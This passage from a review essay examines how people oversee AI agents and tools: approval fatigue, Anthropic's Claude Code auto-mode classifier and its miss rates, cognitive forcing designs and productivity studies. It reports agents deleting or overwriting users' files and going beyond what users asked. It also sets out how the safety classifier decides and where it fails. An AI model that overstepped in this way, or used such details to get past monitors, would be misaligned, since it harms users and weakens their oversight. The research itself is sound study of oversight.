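Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to a "human filter", in which people weakened good suggestions by changing or ignoring them. Players who asked the Advisor for a proposal changed it 29% of the time, and made the trade smaller more often than larger. With the Coach, only 30.5% changed their proposal after feedback, and when responding to someone else's offer, they kept their first decision 96% of the time. Attempting the task first preserved the Coach users' independence, but they made little use of its help.

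The filter doesn't explain the whole result. Accepted trades that began with AI help produced almost the same average combined gain for the two traders in Advisor games (3.20) and Delegate games (3.29). The gains from trades that people proposed by hand differed more, averaging 2.68 in Advisor games and 3.11 in Delegate games. Zhu and colleagues suggest that good proposals from the Delegate raised the quality of everyone's offers, but acknowledge that stronger players may have chosen to play by hand in those games.

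The time limit also put the Advisor and the Coach at a disadvantage. Players had 60 seconds for each proposal, and the AI took more than ten of those seconds to answer, which left less time to think about its advice. Tasks such as writing a budget memo don't usually have such a short time limit.

The game still shows that keeping a decision can lower the result when the tool has accurate information about the user's goal and makes better decisions than the user. In simulations where the AI played every seat, groups gained 59.5%, so it was somewhat better at the game than people were. It also had exact information about what its player wanted, because the value of every chip was fixed. The memo is different because the chatbot has no information about the grant, so even perfect arithmetic might not improve its recommendation.

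### Do light methods fail on complex tasks?

Critics of partial control argue that its less demanding methods work only on tasks simple enough to have little need of them. A person can approve a five-line plan for a memo, but a large project involves hundreds of decisions that no plan anticipates, some of which appear only when the work is well under way. People also seem to oversee less as tasks get harder. Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in some way in 87% of the actions its models took on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that reviewing code line by line could not keep up with what agents produce.

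Defenders can reply that users should keep more of a complex task, or combine several methods. A developer in the study by Kumar and colleagues trusted the agent with self-contained problems but directed it more closely when a problem touched several parts of the code. For a larger budget, the office worker could set the rules for what not to cut, approve the list of cuts and then check only the figures the recommendation depends on. Weiss suggests reviewing at least a sample of any work users delegate regularly.

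Users also need to watch an agent less constantly if it stops to check with them at the right moments, though it can't ask about a problem it has failed to detect. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Wu and colleagues found that 65% of developers wanted agents to check in before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted this when instructions were ambiguous.

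Keeping one part of the task works best for people who know the subject. Dividing a task well, or knowing which figures a recommendation depends on, takes much of the same understanding as doing the task. Novices have less of this understanding, and they most need protection from a tool's mistakes. They may keep the part that feels most like their own work instead of the part where errors do the most harm. For example, an office worker might spend an hour perfecting the tone of a memo but miss a wrong figure, and so recommend cutting a program that costs the department only $5,000.

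## The view that the tool, not the user, should do the routine checking

Keeping part of a task for themselves works only if users concentrate on that part, and nobody can concentrate on everything. Some researchers and tool makers therefore want software to do the routine checking, so that users can focus on the few decisions that need their attention. Others want the tool to make users think when they would otherwise accept an answer too quickly. Both groups expect that simply telling people to be more careful will do little.

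Suppose the office worker has an agent collect her department's costs from 40 files, and it asks for permission 60 times. Fifty-nine of the requests are harmless, but one would overwrite the only copy of this year's budget. If she approves them all without reading, the prompts will have slowed her down without protecting the budget.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue, in which users who approve many requests stop reading them closely, is part of a problem older than agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites earlier findings that few people read or understood the permission screens they saw when installing apps, and that people accepted consent dialogs out of habit when the dialogs looked like familiar boilerplate. With agents, a request may also lack the information a user needs to judge it. The office worker, for example, can't tell from a file name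 that no other copy of the budget exists.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

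Many users admit to paying little attention to permission requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee felt that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to change or delete files or to gain higher privileges.

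*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as limited and compares two hypothetical versions of the same agent, one that asks for approval five times and one that asks hundreds of times. A person might read all five requests but approve the three-hundredth without reading it, even if it is the dangerous one, so the version that asks more often could be less safe. This is a thought experiment, but Anthropic has since published relevant figures.

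### What users of Claude Code approve

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. About half of active users of the command-line version had also created standing rules that let certain commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

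A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of them. The comparison with plans is suggestive because it shows that users are willing to say no. But a plan gives them more to disagree with, including matters of taste, while a command to list some files may have nothing wrong with it. A study would have to include dangerous requests to measure whether users notice them.

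Anthropic tested whether users would approve a dangerous command. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, which took place in a test environment, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated check that reviews the agent's actions in place of the user.

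The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automated check blocked 89%. Anthropic reports the totals and the cases where only one of the two stopped the command. The other numbers are calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

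If the testers had reviewed every command in addition to the automated check, the two together would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. The testers might have done better if the automated check had first removed most of the harmless prompts, but the experiment did not test this.

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but it could partly reflect differences between people, since those who click quickly reach more prompts and Anthropic does not report whether it randomised the timing of the dangerous commands. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers let through about five in six dangerous commands even early on, so many either did not read the prompts from the start or did not recognise the danger.

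The figure may well be higher in ordinary work. The testers were not working on their own projects, and developers who could lose a month of work may read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and the commands were meant to be obvious. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it benefits when customers leave its agent running for longer. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is large enough that the automated check would probably still outperform more motivated users, but the exact figures may differ in ordinary work.

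Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. In 6.3% of manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions, an AI model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. This evidence is closer to real use but harder to interpret, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

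### How an automated check works

An automated check of this kind has to stop dangerous actions without interrupting the user for harmless ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead at once. So do edits inside the project folder, because the user can review and undo them later. Everything else, including running most commands and sending data elsewhere, goes to a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each action.

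The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement, with instructions to block if in doubt. On 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, this stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. If the first stage flags an action, the second reasons about it at more length, which reduced the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4%. Adding the second stage also let through more dangerous actions. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the first stage alone missed 6.6% and the two stages together missed 17%.

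The model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow a bad action. When the model blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the user has to step in.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Someone who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes, for example, has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The test had only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. But it used mistakes that agents had really made, so it may be a better guide to ordinary use than the test with planted commands.

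Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its paid plans from 14 August 2026. It still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that people depend on. It acknowledged in the earlier article that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reads every prompt carefully.

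### What a weak check is worth

The checking rule explains why a low detection rate matters so much. A check pays for itself only if d × p × L > c, so the expected loss from an unchecked action, p × L, has to be more than c ÷ d. With the testers' average detection rate of 13.6%, this gives

p × L > c ÷ 0.136 ≈ 7.4 × c

After 50 prompts, when d is about 5%, the expected loss has to be more than 20 times the cost of the check.

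Suppose that reading a prompt takes ten seconds and that one command in a thousand is dangerous. At the average catch rate, reading every prompt is worthwhile only if a dangerous command would waste more than about 20 hours, or about 56 hours at the lower rate. Users who already have the automated check have much less reason to read every prompt as well. Testers caught only six of the 1,053 commands that the check would have missed, so the expected loss from such commands would have to be about 175 times the time spent reading, though six cases are too few for a precise figure.

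The calculation does not show that users should stop reading prompts. The 13.6% is an average over people who read them and people who clicked through with almost no effort. A developer who studies each command for 30 seconds may catch most of the dangerous ones, but few people will do this 60 times in an afternoon.

### When people do better

People can do much better than Anthropic's testers under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 proposed actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

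| Design | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| An AI model allows some actions and refers the rest to the user | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user sets rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People who had to approve each action stopped about 60% of the unrequested ones. They had only 18 prompts to read, and each prompt described the action and its consequences in plain language. Supervising the agent was their only job, and in the flight simulator people monitored well when they had no competing work. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these conditions helped most.

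The automated review in Yan's study referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, but users then approved 46% of them. An automated check adds little protection if it returns every difficult decision to someone who tends to approve. Anthropic's version blocks the action first, and the agent usually looks for another approach before anyone has to decide.

Of the three designs, letting people set their own rules worked worst. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later, and they then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, since some people may have wanted an extra such as a lounge pass. Participants felt about equally in control with all three designs, so their sense of control was a poor guide to how many unrequested actions they stopped.

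Tool makers can also reduce the number of prompts without an automated judge by running the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can work without reaching anything outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that approving actions automatically inside a sandbox reduced Claude Code's prompts by 84%. A sandbox limits the damage even if no one recognises a dangerous command, but only if it is set up correctly, and some tasks need access to things outside it.

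### Tools that make users think

An automated check for dangerous commands would stop an agent from deleting the customer survey, but it would not detect that a report gives 4% instead of 14%, because writing a figure into a document is a permitted action. To catch errors like this, some designers want the tool to make the user think before accepting the result.

A cognitive forcing function is a design feature that interrupts people at the moment of decision to discourage quick acceptance. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor may have to complete a checklist or rule out another diagnosis before settling on one. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They asked 199 people to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in pictured meals. A simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

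The researchers tried three forcing designs. In one, people had to make their own choice before they saw the AI's suggestion. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for it, and in the third, it appeared only if they clicked a button. Other participants either had no AI or saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a note when the AI was uncertain. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the table combines them.

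| | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| "The system was complex" (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance by a quarter, from 64% to 48%, but people still did much worse with a wrong suggestion than with none. The designs also didn't raise accuracy over all the meals. Judging by the averages, people used the AI's correct suggestions slightly less, which cancelled out most of what they gained by rejecting wrong ones. Forcing designs are therefore most useful when accepting a wrong suggestion does more harm than rejecting a correct one.

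On average, people found the forcing designs more complex, but not significantly more difficult or less appealing. However, people who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that chooses its design by customer ratings may choose one that encourages over-reliance. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more from forcing, at least in choosing the best replacement, so forcing may be least effective for the people who need it most.

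Later results on cognitive forcing are mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, lists it among the methods with positive effects and reports neutral or negative effects for several others. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI advice about whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

A partial explanation also forces some thinking, because the tool shows only part of its solution and the user has to work out the rest. De Jong and colleagues tested this in 2025. According to *AI Watchdog*'s summary, people relied less on wrong answers when they saw a partial solution than when they saw no explanation, but showing the complete solution worked better still. This may be because a complete solution is easier to check, which would fit the evidence that people check more when checking takes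 less effort.

Some designs prompt users to think about their own thinking. *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts* (Singh, Guan and Rieh, 2025) studies messages that encourage people to pause, assess what they understand and consider other perspectives while searching with AI. *Mind Over Machine* (Schneider and Kharlamova, 2025) reports a pilot study of a simpler design, which made ChatGPT's warning about possible errors more noticeable. Users took longer to respond and did more to regulate their own work. This suggests closer monitoring, but the extra time is worthwhile only if people also accept fewer wrong answers.

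Prompts that make users examine an AI's plan are closer to how people now use agents. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks with a plan and draft from an AI, and planted errors in three of the five plans. Some people had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, some had to consider what would happen if an important step failed, some did both and some did neither. Those who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty results, and their overall cognitive load was no higher. People nevertheless rated the two prompts together more helpful.

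Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions prompt reduced over-reliance most effectively, but their data do not fully support this. Over-reliance was significantly lower with the assumptions prompt than with the "what if" prompt, but not significantly lower than with no prompt. An analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks linked the assumptions prompt to less accurate feedback than no prompt. That analysis also reversed the differences between the tasks, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards.

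Microsoft researchers use "tools for thought" to mean AI designed to deepen people's thinking instead of replacing it. In *Rethinking AI in Knowledge Work*, Sarkar, Rintel and colleagues suggest that a tool that drafts a report could also point out where sources conflict, offer other interpretations of the data or prompt the user with probing questions. It might prompt the office worker to check which survey answers support the 4% figure, and she would probably find the mistake when she looked. The researchers give no measurements of how well this works.

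Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a related design in *AI help me think but for myself*. People making investment decisions used one AI that built on their reasoning and another that simply recommended what to do. The AI that built on their reasoning fitted better into their thinking and led to slightly better outcomes. The one that made recommendations took less mental effort to use and offered more new ideas, so people who use a tool to save effort may well prefer it.

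It is also unclear how long these benefits last, because researchers have mostly tested such designs in single sessions (de Jong, 2026, *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*). People may stop to think about a question at first but click through it within days, as they do with permission prompts.

### Trusting the check too much

An automated check is also automation, so users may become complacent about it. Three of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed paid less attention to requests when the agent worked in a controlled environment. That is reasonable as long as the environment contains the agent, but users may also hand over riskier work because they feel protected.

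In the tester experiment, testers let through 910 dangerous commands and the automated check let through 116. As a rough estimate, a typical user would have to expose themselves to almost eight times as many dangerous commands before the automated check left them worse off. With the 17% miss rate from real cases, the estimate is about five times. For a careful user who already catches nine in ten, even a small increase could leave them worse off.

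Users may also misunderstand what the tool has checked. Auto mode looks for actions that are destructive, hard to reverse or aimed outside the user's own environment. It does not judge whether the code works or whether a report is accurate. A user who takes a lack of warnings to mean that the work is good has stopped checking for errors that the tool does not look for.

### Who is responsible

Schneider (2025), in *Human Metacognition in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, notes that users are ultimately responsible for accepting or rejecting AI advice. Critics can object that an automated check leaves users with this responsibility but takes away some of the control that should go with it. If the agent overwrites the budget, the office worker has to explain this to her manager, even though she never saw the request or chose the criteria for allowing it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds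 that commercial agents often make users choose between answering many prompts and accepting an automated reviewer that they may have little or no control over.

Defenders of automated checks can answer that an approval prompt gives users little control if they can't tell what the command will do. The prompt records their agreement, which may help settle who is to blame, but it seldom prevents the harm. Users can also take responsibility before the work starts by deciding what the agent may touch. Claude Code, for example, lets them specify which systems to trust and which actions to always block.

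This answer is convincing only if users know about these settings and can predict what might go wrong, and most people in Yan's study put off such decisions when they could. It also works better for actions than for results, because no setting can correct a wrong figure. The office worker can safely leave the 59 harmless requests to an automated check, but she should copy the budget before she starts because the check may not be able to detect that it is the only copy.

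## Does handing over the work reduce effort?

If the office worker has to copy the budget, set limits for the agent and check what it did, using the agent makes sense only if it saves her more effort than these precautions take. Supporters of each of the four views assume that it does. Even critics who warn about lost control accept that users get something in return.

She could gain by finishing sooner, by doing work that feels easier, or by doing less work in total, including the checking. Suppose she needs three hours to write the price report by hand. If a chatbot drafts it in a minute and she then spends three hours checking it against the survey, she has saved no time, though checking may feel easier than writing. If she sends the draft unchecked and her manager spends three hours on it instead, she has saved time but the company has not.

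### Less effort, but seldom less time

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, measured time and felt effort separately. They wrote 24 tasks that take less than five minutes each, such as naming ten Olympic medalists, explaining how to boil an egg or summarising an article. A group of 836 US adults did some of these tasks, either alone or with the chatbot GPT-4o, while a hidden timer ran. After each task, they answered five questions from the NASA-TLX, a workload questionnaire. Another 401 people only predicted how long the tasks would take.

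| | Tasks on which AI brought a saving | Average saving with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time people expected to save | 18 of 24 | 69 seconds |
| Time people actually saved | 3 of 24 | No significant difference |
| Effort people felt | 15 of 24 | 0.61 points on a 7-point scale |

The three tasks that went faster with AI were listing ten other words for "enjoy", summarising a long article and editing a long text. AI saved an average of 26 seconds on the harder tasks and no time on the easy ones. On a logic problem, people with AI took almost two minutes longer than people without it, although the forecasters had expected AI to save more than two minutes. GPT-4o tended to give long answers to this problem in logical notation, and people spent most of the extra time trying to understand them.

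On average, people predicted well how long tasks would take them without AI, partly because they guessed too low for some kinds of task and too high for others, and the errors offset each other. With AI, the tasks took 58 seconds longer than people had predicted. Yu and colleagues call this a "speedup illusion" and suggest that people confuse less effort with less time. That is plausible, but the study compares people's forecasts with times that mostly came from other people, so it doesn't show that anyone who had just used the chatbot misjudged how long the task had taken.

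The chatbot took only about three seconds to answer. People spent the rest of the time writing requests and dealing with the answers, which is why such a fast tool can save so little time on a short task. Writing the request also took effort. People who pasted in the task instructions were not significantly faster, but they rated the work as slightly easier.

Nine of the 24 tasks in Yu and colleagues' study showed no significant reduction in effort, so their conclusion that AI always reduces effort is too strong. Their effort score also includes how successful and how stressed people felt, so part of the drop may have come from people feeling reassured. Participants faced no consequences for mistakes, so they probably checked less than they would at work.

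### An agent compared with a copilot

Larger tasks leave more room to reduce effort. In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) gave 20 people, mostly students, programming problems that involved fixing bugs, adding features, or collecting and analysing data from the web. Each person worked for 40 minutes with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code and answers questions while the programmer runs everything, and 40 minutes with OpenHands, an agent that can run code itself. All participants used Copilot regularly, and none had used a coding agent before.

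| | Copilot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 25% | 60% |
| User's time per correct solution | 25.1 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| Total time, including the agent's own work | 25.1 minutes | 27.9 minutes |

With the agent, the share of correct solutions rose by 35 percentage points, and users spent half as much of their own time on each. They also reported significantly less cognitive load, and one compared it to autopilot.

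Users did not get their solutions sooner, however. The agent worked for about 15 minutes per solution, which Chen and colleagues did not count as user effort. That is fair if users do something else in the meantime, but these participants had only one task, and one complained of just sitting there. The agent could therefore save users 13 minutes or none, depending on what they can do while they wait. Judging by the standard errors, the time comparison is also based on only about five correct solutions with Copilot and twelve with the agent, too few for a precise estimate.

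The agent saved the most effort on mechanical work. With Copilot, people spent a long time installing the right software before they could run anything, about eight minutes in one case, while the agent did this without being asked. But 55% of participants said they understood Copilot's output better, and participants generally preferred to keep using Copilot. Some of the effort the agent saved might have helped them check the result. The study had no group working without AI, so it measures only the gain from handing over more work.

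### METR's trials with experienced developers

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran its first trial comparing work with and without AI from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers listed tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers had expected AI to make them faster, but tasks took 19% longer with it.

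*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial that began in August 2025. It covered more than 800 tasks and included ten of the original developers.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, original developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
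| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both results from the second trial are consistent with AI making no difference. METR (2026) considers the data unreliable and thinks they probably understate the saving, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it, which would have shown a large saving. Lower pay may also have discouraged people from taking part, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

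The 19% slowdown therefore still holds for early-2025 tools used by developers who knew their own code very well, but it can't be taken as a description of current tools. METR believes developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, but its second trial is only very weak evidence of how much faster.

People's refusals to work without AI offer some evidence about mental effort, though neither trial set out to measure it. METR paid people $50 an hour to work on tasks of their own choosing, and many still didn't want to do half of those tasks without AI. They may have expected to lose time, or found unaided work unpleasant once they were no longer used to it. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

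### Effort that moves into checking

Even when AI makes work faster and easier overall, users take on some new work. In *When Help Hurts* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 60 people did three Python programming tasks with AI suggestions inside the editor, a chat tool, structured prompts or no AI. The same model powered all three tools. With AI, people reported a lower workload, finished faster and wrote more correct code.

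Fan and colleagues estimated people's "verification load", the amount of checking and repair they had to do, from failures, the time until the code first compiled, how much of it people rewrote, pauses, and switches between activities. Stress and fatigue rose from task to task, and verification load explained part of the rise. The effort of checking may therefore build up over a session, much as approval fatigue does, even if each task feels easier than it would by hand. However, people who find a task hard also fail, pause and rewrite more, so the index may partly measure difficulty instead of checking. The experiment was mostly a single session, so it can't show what happens over months.

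People may not notice this extra effort. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) asked 20 computer science students to read six short pieces of Java code, three of them with help from the chatbot Gemini. A small motor on the shoulder or arm vibrated every three to five seconds, and the student pressed a button as soon as they felt it. People respond more slowly when their main task demands more of their attention.

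The students reacted 11.2% more slowly on average with AI. They were still 6.9% slower during a quiz after each reading period, when the chatbot was no longer available. Despite the title, the students did not report that the work felt easier. Their NASA-TLX workload ratings did not differ significantly, and neither did their quiz scores (3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without). With only 20 students, the study could have missed a modest difference in the ratings.

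The study's design gave the chatbot little chance to reduce students' effort. Students had to spend at least two and a half minutes on each piece of code, even if the chatbot had explained it in ten seconds, and many read both the code and the explanation. The result is good evidence that following two sources at once is demanding, but weaker evidence about people who hand over the reading altogether. About a quarter of the students read the explanation instead of the code, and the researchers did not report their reaction times separately.

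Working developers report a similar shift. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), 69% of survey respondents thought they spent less time overall on six development activities, and by the second survey 82% thought they spent less time writing code. Those who answered both surveys reported a significant shift towards checking. One practitioner interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) had to work harder with AI because they were accountable for the result and so had to read it line by line.

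Some of the checking falls on colleagues. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but the firms' software output rose less. After firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Timing only the person who wrote the code would have shown the gain but missed the extra work for reviewers.

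People can also offset the effort they save by taking on more work. According to Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time*, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley found that employees at one US technology company took on more tasks and worked longer hours after adopting AI. Their working days may well have become more tiring even if each task became easier.

### Handing over more decisions does not always mean less work

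It seems natural that users have to think less when they leave more to the tool. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, examined this in more than 84,000 ChatGPT and Gemini conversations about money or health from July to October 2025. As signs of difficulty, they looked for users repeating or rewording an earlier request and users saying that an answer had confused them.

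The table compares the odds of a repeated request in conversations with and without a particular aim. A value of 2 would mean the odds were twice as high with that aim, after adjusting for the topic, the chatbot and several features of the text.

| What the user wanted | What the user left to the AI | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple fact | Supplying information | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| To learn about a subject | Supplying information | 1.80 | 0.99 (not significant) |
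| A comparison of options | Part of the judgement | 1.36 | 1.44 |
| An analysis of personal data | Part of the judgement | 1.56 | 1.61 |
| To have something carried out | Action | 0.91 (not significant) | 2.40 |

Users can't count on saving effort just by giving up more decisions, because effort can vary even when control stays the same. Someone who asks how a pension works and someone who asks for an interest rate both keep every decision, but the first has much more to do because they have to understand the explanation. In finance, learning conversations like the first also had about 2.6 times the odds of a user saying they were confused.

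Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these signs do not measure cognitive load. A user may repeat a request because the chatbot did it badly, and a user who accepts a confusing answer without comment shows no sign of difficulty. The people Shaw and Nave describe as surrendering to AI would also appear to have no difficulty. Requests to carry something out were rare, so the last row is the least certain.

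### Why the results differ

Task length explains part of the disagreement. Writing a request and reading the answer might take a minute, which cancels any time saved on a one-minute task but hardly matters on a five-hour one. This fits the finding by Yu and colleagues that AI saved time only on harder tasks. But developers in the METR study chose tasks of an hour or two and still lost time, so length alone doesn't explain the disagreement.

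Those developers also had less to gain from help because they were experienced and already knew the code. Some participants in the study by Chen and colleagues, by contrast, had to change software they had never seen, and one managed it without knowing how the software was organised. A person who can do the work quickly by hand saves little by handing it over, and may then spend longer correcting the tool.

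The tools have also improved quickly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of active working time to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those who worked with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot compared two models, so it doesn't measure how much time either saves over working by hand. But results obtained with GPT-4o or other early-2025 tools probably understate what current tools save.

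Finally, the studies measured different things. Chen and colleagues left out the time the agent worked alone, while METR's first trial timed whole tasks. Yu and colleagues and White and colleagues both used NASA-TLX ratings, but only White's team also had a measure that did not rely on self-reports. Even self-reports from the same people can conflict. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (2025), developers reported a lower workload in set tasks when they used either Copilot's chat or its in-code suggestions, but not when they used both. In their everyday work, they reported higher cognitive load for tasks done with AI. This may be because people turn to AI when a task is hard, which is a good reason to prefer experiments that assign the tool at random.

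### Which tasks show a real saving

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) offers a way to predict where the savings lie. It divides a user's remaining work into specifying what is new about the task and checking the result. In simplified form,

H ≈ (n + c) × E

where H is the human effort that remains, E is the size of the task, n is the share of it that is new, and c is the effort of checking each unit of work. Suppose the price report is a three-hour job, 10% of it needs fresh decisions, and checking takes 20% as long as writing. The office worker is left with (0.1 + 0.2) × 180 = 54 minutes of work. If a program could compare every figure with the survey for her, c would fall close to zero and she would have about 18 minutes left. Automatic checking does nothing for the other term, because she still has to decide what the report should recommend.

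This is a theoretical framework with invented numbers, but it fits much of the evidence. Handing over work most clearly saves the user time when the work is long or mechanical and the result is easy to judge, as with setting up software, editing a long text or fixing a bug when good tests exist. Delegating a standard report can also save time, but less, because somebody has to read it closely. Users save little or no time on quick tasks they already know how to do, even if delegating feels easier, or when the answer is harder to follow than the original problem.

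Handing routine work to AI doesn't necessarily leave people less mentally tired. *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* cites a workplace study in which people who used AI to replace repetitive tasks had lower burnout scores but no less mental fatigue. Uses that required more oversight increased mental strain.

The saving in effort also shrinks when chatbots are designed to make users think. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), 24 people wrote with several chatbots that added a step or a delay to each exchange. All of these designs raised reported workload above that of ordinary ChatGPT, and many raised it above that of writing without AI. A design that forces people to be more careful may therefore remove their reason for using the tool.

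### An experiment that would settle it

METR has proposed several remedies for the problems in its second trial, including fixed tasks, shorter and better-paid sessions, and assigning each person to work either always or never with AI. An experiment that combined these could give several hundred people the same tasks, ranging from five minutes to two days, and randomly assign each person to use no AI, a chat tool or a current agent. Because the researchers would choose the tasks, participants couldn't hold back those that AI does best. Participants would have to agree to take part before learning their group, and be paid enough to keep those without AI from dropping out.

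Each piece of work would continue until independent reviewers, who did not know how it was made, accepted it by the same standard. The main result would be the total human time needed to reach that point:

total time = specifying + doing + checking + repairing + reviewing by others

People waiting for an agent would have a second real task to work on, and the researchers would count how much of it they finished to see whether the 15 minutes in the study by Chen and colleagues are time saved or just time spent waiting. Participants would also rate their mental demand and respond to the vibrating motor, at least for part of each day. The experiment would run for several weeks so that fatigue could build up.

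If the agent reduced total time on tasks with automatic tests but not on reports, it would mean that checking the output limits how much time the agent saves. If people rated the work as easier while total time and reaction times stayed the same, they would be giving up control to feel more comfortable. Some might still consider that a fair trade, but their employers would have to stop counting it as saved time.

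## Can users tell when a result needs closer checking?

People who skip checks on low-risk tasks to save effort need to recognise high-risk ones. The checking rule depends on their estimates of the loss from an error (L), the probability of an error (p) and the chance that a check would find it (d).

An office worker can usually judge in advance how much harm an error in a report would do. It is harder for her to judge how likely the report is to contain an error and how likely she is to find it by checking. If she finds nothing wrong, the report may be correct, or her check may have missed an error.

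### What people say about when they check

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, eight students and four professionals, about times when they had accepted its work without checking it. They said they checked more when a task was important, and less when they were in a hurry, uninterested or already confident in the tool. One would not use AI output directly for high-priority work. Another checked the tool's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job.

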